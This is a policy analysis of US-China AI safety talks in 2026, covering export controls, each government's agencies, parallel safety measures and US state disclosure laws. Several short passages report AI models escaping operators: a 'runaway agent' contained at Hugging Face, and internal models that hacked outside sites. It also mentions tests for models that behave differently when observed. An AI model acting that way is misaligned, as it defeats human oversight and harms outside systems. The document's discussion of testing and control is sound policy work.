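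The Foreign Ministry dismissed the advisory as smears, according to Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026). The Commerce Ministry accused Washington of pursuing a monopoly on computing power and threatened countermeasures if it punished Chinese companies. In the same statement, carried in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry said it was still willing to hold constructive talks. Despite the grievance, the New York exchange went ahead eleven days later.

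The advisory came five days after Xiao asked both governments to avoid new restrictions before talks. It made accusations and imposed no restrictions, but it did not help. The agencies listed Z.ai among the offenders, although Xiao had pointed out that an open model from the company helped contain OpenAI's runaway agent at Hugging Face.

Chips caused friction all year. Around the time of the May summit, Reuters reported that Washington had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each. But American rules issued in January required the chips to pass through the United States for testing and a share of the revenue to go to the US government. Fudan University researchers wrote that these conditions heightened Chinese fears of tampering and hidden backdoors. They called chips the most "readily verifiable test" of both sides' sincerity in the AI dialogue.

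By that test, November went badly. On the 19th, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, a US rule on advanced chips took effect. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires a licence for such chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule restricts Chinese laboratories' access to overseas data centres, where they had used chips they could not import.

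American officials can defend each of these steps as a response to copying or to a real danger. A Chinese official could accept that defence and still conclude that the US government would use a disclosure against a Chinese company.

### Why safety can look like containment

Chinese observers also have American statements to cite. Bessent said around the May summit that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead". He also wanted to put American values into AI practices and "roll those out to the world". On 14 May, while the leaders were meeting, Anthropic warned in a new paper that Chinese laboratories could use loopholes in the export controls to catch up. Anthropic is among the companies that speak most about AI's dangers, so a Chinese reader could easily conclude that promoting AI safety and slowing China down are the same project.

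Cai Cuihong, the Fudan scholar who rejected review frameworks defined by the United States alone, warned that AI security should not become an "all-purpose justification" for restricting civilian AI, open models and scientific exchange, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong quoted by Asia Times, expected the September talks to produce only "toothless" clauses. He accused Washington of seeking global rules that would keep other countries permanently behind.

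China once thought the same of nuclear treaties. In another chapter of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace book, Guo Xiaobing writes that China condemned the Non-Proliferation Treaty throughout the 1960s and 1970s as a tool to protect the American and Soviet monopoly. China joined the treaty in the 1990s, when it had long had nuclear weapons of its own. This kind of suspicion can therefore fade, though in this case it took decades.

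The same suspicion helps to explain why Beijing prefers the United Nations as the main forum. The United States enters bilateral talks with better chips and usually better models, but at the UN China can appeal to developing countries that also want access to the technology. The 2025 white paper rejects "discriminatory and exclusive" rules written by groups of countries, especially when they are used as an excuse for sanctions. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun described the dialogue with Washington as part of a relationship based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). The preference for the UN is also convenient for Beijing because nearly two hundred governments would probably take longer than two to agree on anything as specific as a testing rule.

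### Secrecy about accidents

China's weakness explains much less of its secrecy about accidents and safety practice. If a Chinese company reported that a model had escaped from a test, or described how it checks for that, Washington would learn little that could help it tighten export controls, unless the report also gave details of the hardware. Most of this information would be safe to release under Wu's own way of sorting it.

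Foreign pressure also cannot explain what the Chinese state keeps from its own citizens. Wu recounts that China opened the destroyer Guangzhou to the Russian public in 2007, but to the Chinese public only in 2010. He criticises his own government for classifying too much and for having no proper procedure for declassifying information. He also traces military secrecy partly to a closed political culture, in which citizens have little power to make officials release information.

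The best Chinese reply is that a rival can use even harmless information to make accusations. An accident report might show that a Chinese model was more capable than Americans had thought, and US agencies could cite it as proof of recklessness or copying. The people who wrote the report might then face the travel problems that Xiao worries about.

Chinese officials can also argue that China accepts scrutiny when the same rules bind everyone. By the Chinese government's count, the country had received 701 inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention by the end of 2024, more than any other member, and 508 of them were at civilian factories. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Chinese Perspectives on Transparency and Security* also describes treaty commitments that required China to give closely guarded information to international bodies. According to Wu, the US Senate attached limits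 to chemical weapons inspections when it approved that convention. The US government also classifies some of its AI tests.

This is a good answer to a demand that China report to Washington while Washington is preparing sanctions, but it does not explain why China would hide an accident from its own public. It is also a weaker answer to a very small request, such as the incident message Qi proposes in the collection by Xiao and colleagues. The message would contain the time, the sector affected, how confident the sender is about who or what was responsible, any signs of fakery, and the steps taken to contain the problem. It would not have to reveal a company's chips or training methods. If Beijing refused to send even this after American restrictions had eased, weakness would no longer be a plausible excuse.

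## The case that neither government has a body able to negotiate and deliver

Beijing might also fail to send such a message because nobody there clearly has the job, and Washington could fail for the same reason. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a briefing from mid-2026, argues that this lack of clear responsibility may be a more immediate obstacle than distrust. According to the briefing, neither government has yet connected the experts who can test a frontier model, the officials who can make a company act on the result, and the diplomats who can make promises abroad.

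The briefing calls the problem an "expertise-authority gap", because in both capitals the people who know most about testing models have little power and those with power cannot judge a test for themselves. It builds on the work of Paul Triolo, a DGA Group analyst and honorary fellow of the society's China centre. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, Triolo hopes the talks will produce a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines on cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation and model theft. On both sides, a different group of agencies handles each of those subjects.

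The Asia Society accepts that distrust and competition remain fundamental. It argues only that leaders who do want to cooperate will end up with "a channel rather than a process", meaning that they will have someone to talk to but nobody to do the work between meetings.

### Who does what in each capital

The briefing divides the governance of frontier models into five functions. The table lists the main bodies under each, though several are involved in more than one.

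| Function | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | CAISI; Energy Department laboratories | State-backed laboratories and institutes, several of them in CnAISDA |
| Security review | National Security Agency (NSA); National Cyber Director | CAC; public security and state security ministries; the army |
| Industrial policy | Commerce Department; White House science office | Industry ministry; planning commission; science ministry |
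| Diplomacy | Treasury; State Department | Foreign Ministry; Commerce Ministry |
| Political authorisation | The president | Xi and the party commissions |

CAISI has the largest group of model testers in the US government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have all agreed to let it evaluate advanced models, but it cannot license a model or stop a release. In April the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job, because he had worked for Anthropic, which was then in dispute with the administration. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while the government implemented a new executive order.

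The Energy Department has narrower expertise. Since April 2024, its nuclear security agency and national laboratories have tested, in a top-secret setting, whether Anthropic's models could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. The Asia Society thinks these weapons could be the easiest early subject for technical exchange, because neither government wants third parties to acquire them. Cyberattacks are harder to discuss because American officials accuse China of hacking US infrastructure.

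The NSA, which breaks into foreign networks and protects American ones, has far more influence in Washington than CAISI. The briefing says the NSA will probably insist on a large role in judging models, but would be an awkward choice for a first meeting with the Chinese because it is a spy agency. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, has also tried to take the lead. His White House office helped draft the June order, which sets up voluntary, classified tests of models' cyber abilities. But the office mainly coordinates the defence of computer networks, which is poor preparation for judging whether a model could help make a pathogen or escape its operators.

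The State Department's arms control bureau already deals with escalation and emerging technology. It would be well suited to talks about weapons, but less suited to talks about when a company may release a commercial product.

The Treasury leads the AI dialogue because the dialogue grew out of trade negotiations that Trump had put Bessent in charge of. The department has little experience with AI, and the Asia Society expects Bessent's small staff to struggle to coordinate everyone else. He also has no authority over CAISI, which belongs to the Commerce Department under Howard Lutnick. The two departments have differed over chip restrictions. When asked about this after Shenzhen, Bessent said officials were "all committed to following President Trump's instructions", according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Presidential instructions may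 settle a dispute over chips, but a president is unlikely to have time to decide technical questions about how to test a model.

Some of this division comes from American law. In an essay published in Taipei Times (2024), the legal scholar Karman Lucero wrote that the United States governs AI sector by sector, partly to avoid excessive regulation and partly because of constitutional and practical limits on the government. Merging the offices that handle AI would not remove those limits.

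In China, the CAC comes closest to controlling releases. It runs the registration process that a generative AI service must pass and requires security assessments from companies that build large language models. But its main job is information control. Zhuang Rongwen, who has led it since 2018, is also a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department.

Other Chinese bodies share the remaining authority over AI. The industry ministry writes technical standards, the planning commission steers investment and data centres, and the science ministry funds research. The public security ministry polices networks, the state security ministry handles intelligence, and the army tracks commercial breakthroughs through its own units. According to the Asia Society, no Chinese body both specialises in the risks of frontier models and has authority across all these fields.

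Many Chinese experts would reject the comparison with Washington. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports their view that China already has a fairly comprehensive system involving many agencies, while the United States lacks even a basic federal framework. They ask why Washington presents itself as the leader on AI safety. They have a point about rules, but a country with plenty of rules can still lack anyone able to answer a foreign government's question about a dangerous model. Geopolitechs acknowledged in a reply to a reader that Chinese agencies were still competing to lead AI governance at home and abroad.

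### CAISI and CnAISDA

CnAISDA would be the obvious place for American testers to start if they wanted to compare methods with Chinese testers. It appeared in February 2025, around the time of an AI summit in Paris, backed by Andrew Yao, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, and Xue Lan, a governance scholar at Tsinghua.

CAISI is a government office with its own testers, whereas CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and a think tank attached to the industry ministry. The network does not test models, although several members do. The Shanghai laboratory also wrote a risk framework with Concordia AI, an organisation that connects Chinese and foreign safety researchers. According to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, the framework requires tests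 for extreme dangers before release. However, it does not bind other developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

CAISI also has closer ties to developers. The Asia Society believes that CnAISDA has good relations with the leading Chinese companies, but sees no sign that Chinese testers work as closely with them as CAISI's testers do with American companies. Chinese technical institutes also appear to lack comparable links to government experts on cyberattacks and biological weapons, which they would need to run classified tests.

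CnAISDA has no authority to negotiate, and CAISI cannot promise that an American company will delay a model. Both would also face political obstacles in a meeting. CAISI has assessed Chinese models, so Beijing may see it as a participant in the technology contest. The Beijing Academy has been on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist, since 2025.

Even a technical conversation between them could go wrong. Chinese researchers argue that they need access to a model to assess its safety properly, and many in Washington hear that as a request for American technology, much as they did when the Chinese think tank asked for Mythos.

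### How ministries can block one another under one leadership

Chinese ministries can obstruct each other even though the party leadership has the last word. The political scientists Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg offered an explanation in *Policy Making in China* (1988), a study of energy decisions, including the long dispute over the Three Gorges Dam. Scholars now call their model "fragmented authoritarianism".

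China's political system is authoritarian, but it is fragmented below the leaders. Ministries and provinces hold the same rank, and bodies of equal rank cannot give each other binding orders. A policy that touches several of them needs the consent of each, so any of them can bargain or stall. When they cannot agree, they pass the dispute up to the leaders. Nobody outside the system can overrule the leaders, and they can impose almost any answer, but they have time for only a few disputes.

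Xi has tried to reduce the stalling by moving decisions out of the ministries and into party commissions. The party created a National Security Commission in 2013. In 2018 it turned several looser "leading groups", including one for cyberspace, into permanent commissions, and in 2023 it added a commission for science and technology. The senior leaders who run these bodies outrank any minister, so they can settle disputes that would once have dragged on.

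AI, however, falls under all three of those commissions and the party's military commission. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, has posts on the security and cyberspace commissions. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang oversees technology policy and economic planning. Zhang Guoqing, another vice premier, oversees industry, while He Lifeng handles finance and the trade talks with Washington. The Asia Society calls this fragmentation "by design" and says that since the 2022 party congress Xi has balanced senior leaders' portfolios instead of putting one of them in charge of all AI policy.

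Central control can therefore weaken a negotiator's position. If only Xi can settle a dispute between the security and technology sides of the system, everyone below him has a reason to wait, since officials may be held responsible for conceding something too early and are fairly safe if they say nothing.

Suppose an American negotiator asked a Chinese diplomat to promise that Chinese companies would test every frontier model for the ability to carry out cyberattacks. The CAC would probably have to change its registration process. The planning commission might object to the delay, the state security ministry might not want foreigners to learn the results, and the army might demand an exemption. The diplomat could not overrule any of them, because the Foreign Ministry lacks the rank and budget to direct these bodies. The ministry also relies heavily on outside experts, including those at Tsinghua,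 for technical advice.

A careful Chinese diplomat would repeat the agreed language and report back to Beijing. An American negotiator could easily take this for concealment. Sometimes it would be, and the American would find it hard to tell caution from concealment.

The Commerce Ministry has more power of its own because it can restrict Chinese exports, but the planning commission can overrule it in sensitive cases. The Foreign Ministry and the Commerce Ministry have each made announcements about the dialogue, so it is unclear which one speaks for it. When Mao Ning declined in October to name the department responsible, she may have been unsure who was in charge or politely avoiding the question.

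### Who went to Geneva

The Geneva meeting of May 2024 is the best-documented test of the argument. Tarun Chhabra, the White House's senior director for technology and national security, led the American delegation with Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. The Chinese Foreign Ministry chose its Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs to lead the Chinese side, although its arms control department also handles some AI issues. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the science and industry ministries, and the planning commission had supporting roles.

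Accounts differ on which side lacked technical experts. MacCarthy and Schonander, like McGuire, say that the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign-policy officials, and they call the meeting a mismatch. The Asia Society faults both sides and describes a channel made up of generalist diplomats and White House staff, with no institution that had both technical capacity and authority over frontier models.

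Part of the disagreement may be over the meaning of "technical". Chhabra and Center specialised in technology policy, so they knew far more about AI than an ordinary diplomat, but their offices did not test models. The Chinese regulators in supporting roles may have included people with engineering knowledge. None of these accounts lists the full delegations, so the point remains unsettled. In all of them, foreign-policy officials led for China, and those officials had no power over the regulators who came with them.

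It is less clear that sending the wrong people caused the poor result. Beijing's choice of delegation probably reflected what it wanted from the meeting. According to Geopolitechs, China treated the AI talks as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had once used climate talks, while the Americans wanted a specialised channel on risk. A regional department is a sensible choice for steadying relations but a poor one for specialised talks on risk. Lucero, writing for Project Syndicate after the meeting, also blamed the difference in goals. He thought AI was too broad for a single treaty and recommended several narrower bargains along with unofficial talks.

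The Asia Society goes further and says the Geneva channel failed to survive the change of president mainly because generalists had staffed it. But Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, says in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, and that they "didn't seem particularly interested in it". A standing group of technical staff might have kept exchanging some emails, but it could hardly have held official meetings that the White House did not want.

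The New York talks in September 2026 had a different weakness. Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*). He Lifeng sits on the party's Politburo and has allies inside the planning commission, so he could probably get more done in Beijing than the diplomats who went to Geneva. But Sedensky mentions no model testers on either side.

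Trade officials can start the exchange on testing methods that Bessent expects, but they cannot conduct it. The incident channel has the same problem, since EconoTimes found in mid-November that no one had publicly said who would staff it.

There was a rumour in the summer that China might send Cai Qi to lead its side. MacCarthy and Schonander worried that this would make the first meeting too political. They quote Triolo as saying that such a senior figure would help only if both governments also brought people with real knowledge of cyber operations, intelligence and the laboratories. MacCarthy and Schonander propose that each side send a delegation pairing senior officials with technical experts from the main agencies. That would be much quicker to arrange than a new agency.

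### Would a competent agency on each side have produced an agreement?

The timing of the talks suggests that an agency alone would not have been enough. The United States already had its AI Safety Institute, later renamed CAISI, at the time of the Geneva meeting, and China gained CnAISDA nine months later. The two countries were better equipped to discuss model testing in 2025 than they had been in Geneva, yet their governments' discussion of AI safety lapsed that year.

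Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. Within about six weeks Beijing announced the new dialogue, although neither government had built an agency with the powers the Asia Society wants. Fear of what the model could do seems to have changed minds in Washington. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out at the time that Chinese models would probably soon have similar abilities, which gave each side a reason to care about the other's precautions.

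The leaders have also made promises without such an agency. In Lima, Biden and Xi could agree on human control of nuclear weapons because each already commanded his own forces and no company had to change anything. The same was true of the understanding on military AI in Shenzhen, though officials who knew the weapons might have settled which decisions it covers.

A promise about commercial models is harder, because someone has to decide which models count and which results should worry a government, and then make companies comply. The Asia Society's argument is most convincing here, since even two presidents who badly wanted a testing agreement would need people to write it and run it.

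The two governments could also have created those jobs by now, so the lack of an agency may reflect a lack of will. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A president with that view has little reason to build a powerful evaluator. His White House removed CAISI's head within days, and his officials stopped its reports. But those decisions came from domestic disputes over Anthropic and how to carry out the June order, and had little to do with China. Some in Washington also fear that even voluntary reviews will grow into a licensing system. A testing agreement would require Washington to be willing both to deal with Beijing and to regulate its own companies, and it could be willing to do the first but not the second.

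China can create new bodies when its leaders see a need. In 2023 it set up the National Data Administration, partly to loosen big technology companies' hold on their data. It could presumably create an evaluator for frontier models too, so the lack of one suggests that Xi has not made it a priority or prefers to keep responsibility for the subject divided. But a new institution may achieve less than expected, as companies reportedly resisted even the data agency's early efforts to inventory their data.

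The Asia Society offers the more innocent explanation that governments usually take years to build institutions for a new technology. It cites the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme after the Second World War. Congress created the commission in 1946, seventeen years before the hotline and the limit on nuclear tests, so expertise did not produce those agreements by itself. But the United States had also set up a separate arms control agency in 1961, so it had specialists ready when the Cuban crisis came.

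There may not be that much time with AI. The Asia Society expects at least one to two years of work before the dialogue has a settled structure. It foresees technical channels between expert bodies, under political oversight, and a few narrow measures on risks that both sides already recognise, rather than a single treaty.

Some useful steps would need no new institution. Each government could name a technical contact, or send its testers to the same conference with permission to talk. According to the briefing, American officials, including CAISI's, have so far not engaged seriously with China's AI safety researchers, even at international meetings that both attended. As a sign of Beijing's intentions, the briefing suggests watching whether the Chinese delegation includes Zeng Yi, a scientist who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing and has served on a UN advisory body on AI.

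## The case for cooperation that needs little openness

Some American analysts want little more from the dialogue for now than meetings between testers. They accept the sceptics' main point, that Washington cannot take Beijing's word, but think the talks can still be useful. They also don't expect the two political systems to become more alike. Castro (2025), in *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*, argued that the two countries can keep their different laws and still compare notes on how models behave and how to stress-test them.

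Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, makes the fullest case in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), which proposes "AI safety in parallel". Each government would act on dangers that threaten its own security, whatever the other did, and would tell the other roughly what it was doing. The two would not trade concessions. Sheehan thinks the Americans should walk away if Chinese officials only want to trade safety measures for chips.

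### Why a false report would gain little

Suppose Chinese officials believe that a new model could help criminals break into Chinese banks, and that a month of testing would probably reveal the problem. They have good reason to order the test even if no American company runs one. If they then tell Washington about the test, they have little to gain by lying, because Washington has offered nothing in return.

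In a bargain where each country delays its models only because the other does, a government can gain a month on its rival by secretly skipping the delay. Each side therefore needs proof that the other is waiting.

Parallel steps require less disclosure because no American decision would depend on the result of a particular Chinese test. Washington would need only a general idea of what Chinese testers look for. Parallel steps also require less commitment, since neither president has to promise that his successors will continue. Each government uses the powers it already has over companies.

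However, the argument overlooks an incentive to lie. Sheehan also wants the talks to calm the race, because leaders who know nothing about the other side's precautions will assume it has none. If reassuring reports could make Washington or Beijing hurry less, the other government would have something to gain from sending false ones.

Sheehan argues that the listeners need not believe what they hear. When Chinese officials say they take a risk "very seriously", the Americans can ask how they test for it, and the conversation will often show whether the officials have thought hard about the problem. He concedes that evidence of understanding does not guarantee action. Such questioning works only if both sides send people who know the subject.

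Other supporters give reasons why each side might want its rival to be careful. Hass and Chan, in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, discuss "safety arbitrage", in which criminals look for whichever country's model has the weakest safeguards. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, would reduce it with shared but nonbinding guidelines on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that party rule itself gives Chinese leaders a motive. A runaway AI that caused chaos across China could threaten the party's hold on power, and the party probably fears a rushed American model more than a Chinese one. This is a guess about what Chinese leaders think, but it fits Xi's repeated calls for human control.

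### What the Lima statement can support

MacCarthy and Schonander offer the 2024 Lima promise on nuclear weapons as a model. They say the two governments negotiated when and where to announce it, while each had its own reasons for keeping humans in charge. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* (2026) also cites the promise as evidence that limited agreement is possible.

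The Shenzhen understanding on military AI looks similar. In *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent insists that competition between the two countries will not affect it. In the same interview, he says that American laboratories must keep their lead, as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are already using. He evidently sees no conflict between the understanding and keeping that lead.

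But the Lima statement was an easy case because it required nothing of any company. It is also vague enough for readers to disagree about what it means. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) describe it as an agreement to avoid integrating AI into nuclear command systems, which goes well beyond what the White House reported.

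### What each side could share

Bucknall and colleagues, who are based mainly in Britain and the United States, examined how rivals could work together on AI safety without helping each other too much. They distinguish coordination, in which countries pursue a common goal independently, such as by taking parallel steps, from collaboration, in which they do the work jointly.

They considered whether each kind of technical work might advance dangerous AI abilities in general, help a rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give someone a chance to sabotage a shared system. They judged cooperation to be easier on common protocols and verification research than on shared infrastructure and model evaluation. Protocols mostly contain what both sides already know.

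The table applies their reasoning, and the proposals of Sheehan, Chan, and MacCarthy and Schonander, to the subjects most likely to come up.

| Subject | Could be shared | Would stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Broad categories and red lines | The exact level of cyber ability that would trigger action |
| Tests | General methods; ways to spot a model that behaves differently under test | Tricks for drawing out a model's full ability at dangerous tasks; results for unreleased models |
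| Open-weight models | Safeguards that are hard to remove | Weaknesses that nobody has yet fixed |
| Security of closed models | General standards for protecting weights | The weights themselves; a company's actual defences |
| Misuse and accidents | A common definition of an incident; patterns of misuse | Details of vulnerable networks |

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and the obvious reason to hide them is that anyone who copies them can run the model. The reasons to hide cyber thresholds are less obvious. A rival that knew the precise threshold would know how capable a model could become before the other government reacted, and might be able to infer which defences that government considers weak. Bucknall and colleagues point out that estimating the danger to a country's networks can require detailed knowledge of those networks.

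Testing methods offer more room for cooperation. At a Brookings event in October, Sheehan suggested discussing how to test whether a model might escape human control and how to build secure sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test models. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Chan recommended "selective sharing" at the same event. The two sides could start with accidents that are already public and add more over time. A Chinese official could join that first conversation without revealing any secrets, although Chan thinks even a limited dialogue needs approval from the top in Beijing.

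Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, are another practical subject for talks. Developers have little control over whether safeguards stay in place after a model is downloaded, which MacCarthy and Schonander call an unsolved technical problem. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* cites an evaluation in which Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, refused requests for help with bioweapons less reliably than American models did. Americans would benefit from better safeguards on a model like that. But MacCarthy and Schonander warn that China would see pressure to abandon open models as an attempt to hold back its industry.

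Tsinghua CISS, Xiao Qian's centre, suggests borrowing three risk categories from the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by scientists from many countries: misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions, and systemic risks. The experts Kimmel polled for ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* rated limiting AI help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons highly for feasibility and value combined. The ChinaFile contributor proposes that both countries screen orders for synthetic DNA, which would reveal almost nothing about either country's models.

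The United States set a precedent for sharing a safety device with an enemy in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. An accidental detonation could have led to war, so Americans were safer if Soviet weapons had good locks too. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the early locks were also simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive details of the weapons.

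### What 44 documents have in common

Supporters of talks can also point to a good deal of common ground in the two countries' documents on AI. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 30 Chinese and 14 American documents collected in April 2024, including regulations, technical standards, company papers and two draft Chinese laws by scholars. The researchers read the documents line by line in the original languages and labelled 430 passages by the risk or governance method each discussed.

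Two of the researchers then independently graded the overlap on each subject and settled disagreements by discussion. "Strong" meant that most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" meant some agreement with important differences, and "weak" meant that the two countries mostly understood the subject differently or stressed different things.

The overlap was strong on two risks, unreliable systems and users knowing too little about the systems they deal with. It was also strong on using AI to improve safety and on consulting companies, experts and the public. It was moderate on dangerous capabilities, model evaluation, outside audits and model registration, and weak on privacy, legal liability and rules requiring developers to disclose information about their systems.

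There are some large differences behind the moderate grades. American documents addressed whether a model would make it easier to build a weapon. A Chinese benchmark also covered hazardous chemicals, but classed them as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. A Chinese standards committee mentioned chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 text and dropped the reference from a later draft. The American documents favoured outside audits as an independent check, while the Chinese ones treated them more as an option for companies that could not do the work themselves.

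Two officials could therefore agree that "model evaluation" is essential but have different tests in mind. Siddiqui and colleagues also had limited evidence of how either country applied its rules, and they did not formally measure how consistently they labelled the passages. Their American material drew heavily on Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump has since rescinded.

The Chinese documents are also dated, and the changes since then partly favour the dialogue. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, cites Concordia AI's finding that Chinese concern has shifted from what AI systems can say to what they can do. Monthly output of Chinese papers on frontier safety rose by about 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026. Chinese and American experts may now have more to discuss than in 2024. But only five of ten leading Chinese developers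 published safety test results with any release over the past year, which is a reason not to judge Chinese practice by Chinese documents.

### When caution costs time

Parallel steps may fail when a government most needs to show restraint. A month of testing may be worthwhile whatever the rival does, but a year's delay probably isn't if the rival could use that year to take the lead. Each government might prefer that both wait but refuse to wait alone. Bessent gave almost exactly this reason in September for rejecting a pause. Each government is also likely to care most about damage at home, so it may take too few precautions against an accident that would mostly hurt people abroad.

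Sheehan accepts that his approach may not be enough. He treats a binding agreement as a bonus because he thinks one with real force is probably impossible for now. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, told the Brookings audience that arms control was the wrong framework at this stage, partly because negotiators lack the data it would need. MacCarthy and Schonander would postpone red lines and limits on releases until the two sides had built some confidence. If they are right, the realistic alternative to parallel steps today is no cooperation.

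Companies and governments sometimes slow down for their own reasons. The Center for American Progress reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused training on new models in July, after each disclosed that its internal models had hacked outside sites. In June, a US government order had taken two Anthropic models off the market for weeks. Neither the companies nor the government waited for a promise from China. But the delays were short, and the companies largely resumed training once they had strengthened their safeguards.

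Thorbecke hopes that better visibility will at least stop suspicion from becoming an excuse for recklessness. But leaders who learned that the other side tested very little might decide that their own caution was pointless.

The Center for American Progress goes beyond parallel steps, urging the two governments to define a threat serious enough to justify slowing development and to explore "pacing the frontier" together. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had called for international efforts of this kind in an open letter. Anthropic said it would welcome coordinated pacing if the mechanism were lawful, effective and verifiable. Verification would require inspection or some other check, which parallel steps were supposed to avoid.

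### Lessons for a rival

Exchanges about testing could also help a rival build more dangerous models. Testers look for ways to draw out a model's best performance so they can learn the most it can do, and a developer can use the same methods to improve a product. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", an instruction that greatly improved results on many tasks and that developers later built into some models. A weapons programme could also use a numerical test of a dangerous ability to check whether its model was getting better.

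Sheehan would judge each exchange by how much it helps safety compared with capability. If a technique made a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable, he argues, Americans should want even their adversaries to use it. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody can yet measure safety that precisely, especially before a rival has tried the technique. Sheehan also expects useful ideas to come from China, whose researchers have done inventive work with far less computing power.

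The Center for American Progress goes further and proposes that both countries publish their latest research on alignment (making models do what people intend) and on keeping models under control. It thinks the United States might gain by sharing some of its own work even if China published nothing, because Chinese developers could use that work to make their open models safer.

It would limit this offer to alignment and control, but that boundary is hard to draw. For example, developers train many chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, a method that Bucknall and colleagues cite as improving both safety and performance. When technical details seem too risky to share, Sheehan would discuss only broad approaches to testing. That would reveal less but also do less to make Chinese models safer.

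## What each side discloses about frontier AI now

American AI companies tell the public more about safety than most Chinese companies do. But the US government now publishes very little of what it knows about frontier models, and Chinese regulators have stronger legal powers than American ones to make companies explain themselves. Neither government can easily share what it learns with the other.

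### What American companies must publish

No federal law requires AI companies to publish their safety tests, so three states have written their own laws. All three define a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 computing operations, or a hundred trillion trillion. The heaviest duties fall on large developers, meaning companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The table is based on a comparison in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Latham & Watkins.

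| Duty | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties a year later |
| Publish a safety framework (large developers) | Yes | Yes | From January 2028 |
| Publish a report with each new frontier model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report a critical safety incident to the state | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
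| Warn an authority of imminent danger to life | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Pay for an independent audit (large developers) | No | No | Every year from January 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The framework describes how a company decides that a model could be catastrophically dangerous and how it responds. The company must publish a report on each model by the time it releases the model. In the report, a large developer summarises its tests for catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The laws define a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also result from a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human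 oversight, or escaping control.

Leading companies already published "system cards" with much of this information, and California accepts a system card in place of the report. But the law adds a penalty for materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute. A developer may black out trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must describe what it removed and keep the original for five years.

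Illinois goes further. From 2028, auditors will see a company's unredacted documents and judge whether it has followed the law. The company must publish a redacted copy of the auditors' report within 30 days.

New York is still preparing to enforce its RAISE Act. The state's attorney general announced an enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Large developers must also register with the state, and privately held ones must name anyone who owns 5 per cent or more of the company. The state will publish a list of registered developers.

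### Gaps in the state laws

Individual incident reports stay confidential. California exempts them from its public records law and will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027. New York will do the same from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. California's officials may forward a report to the federal government after weighing trade secrets and national security, but they don't have to, so Bessent may never see a report that he might want to raise with Beijing.

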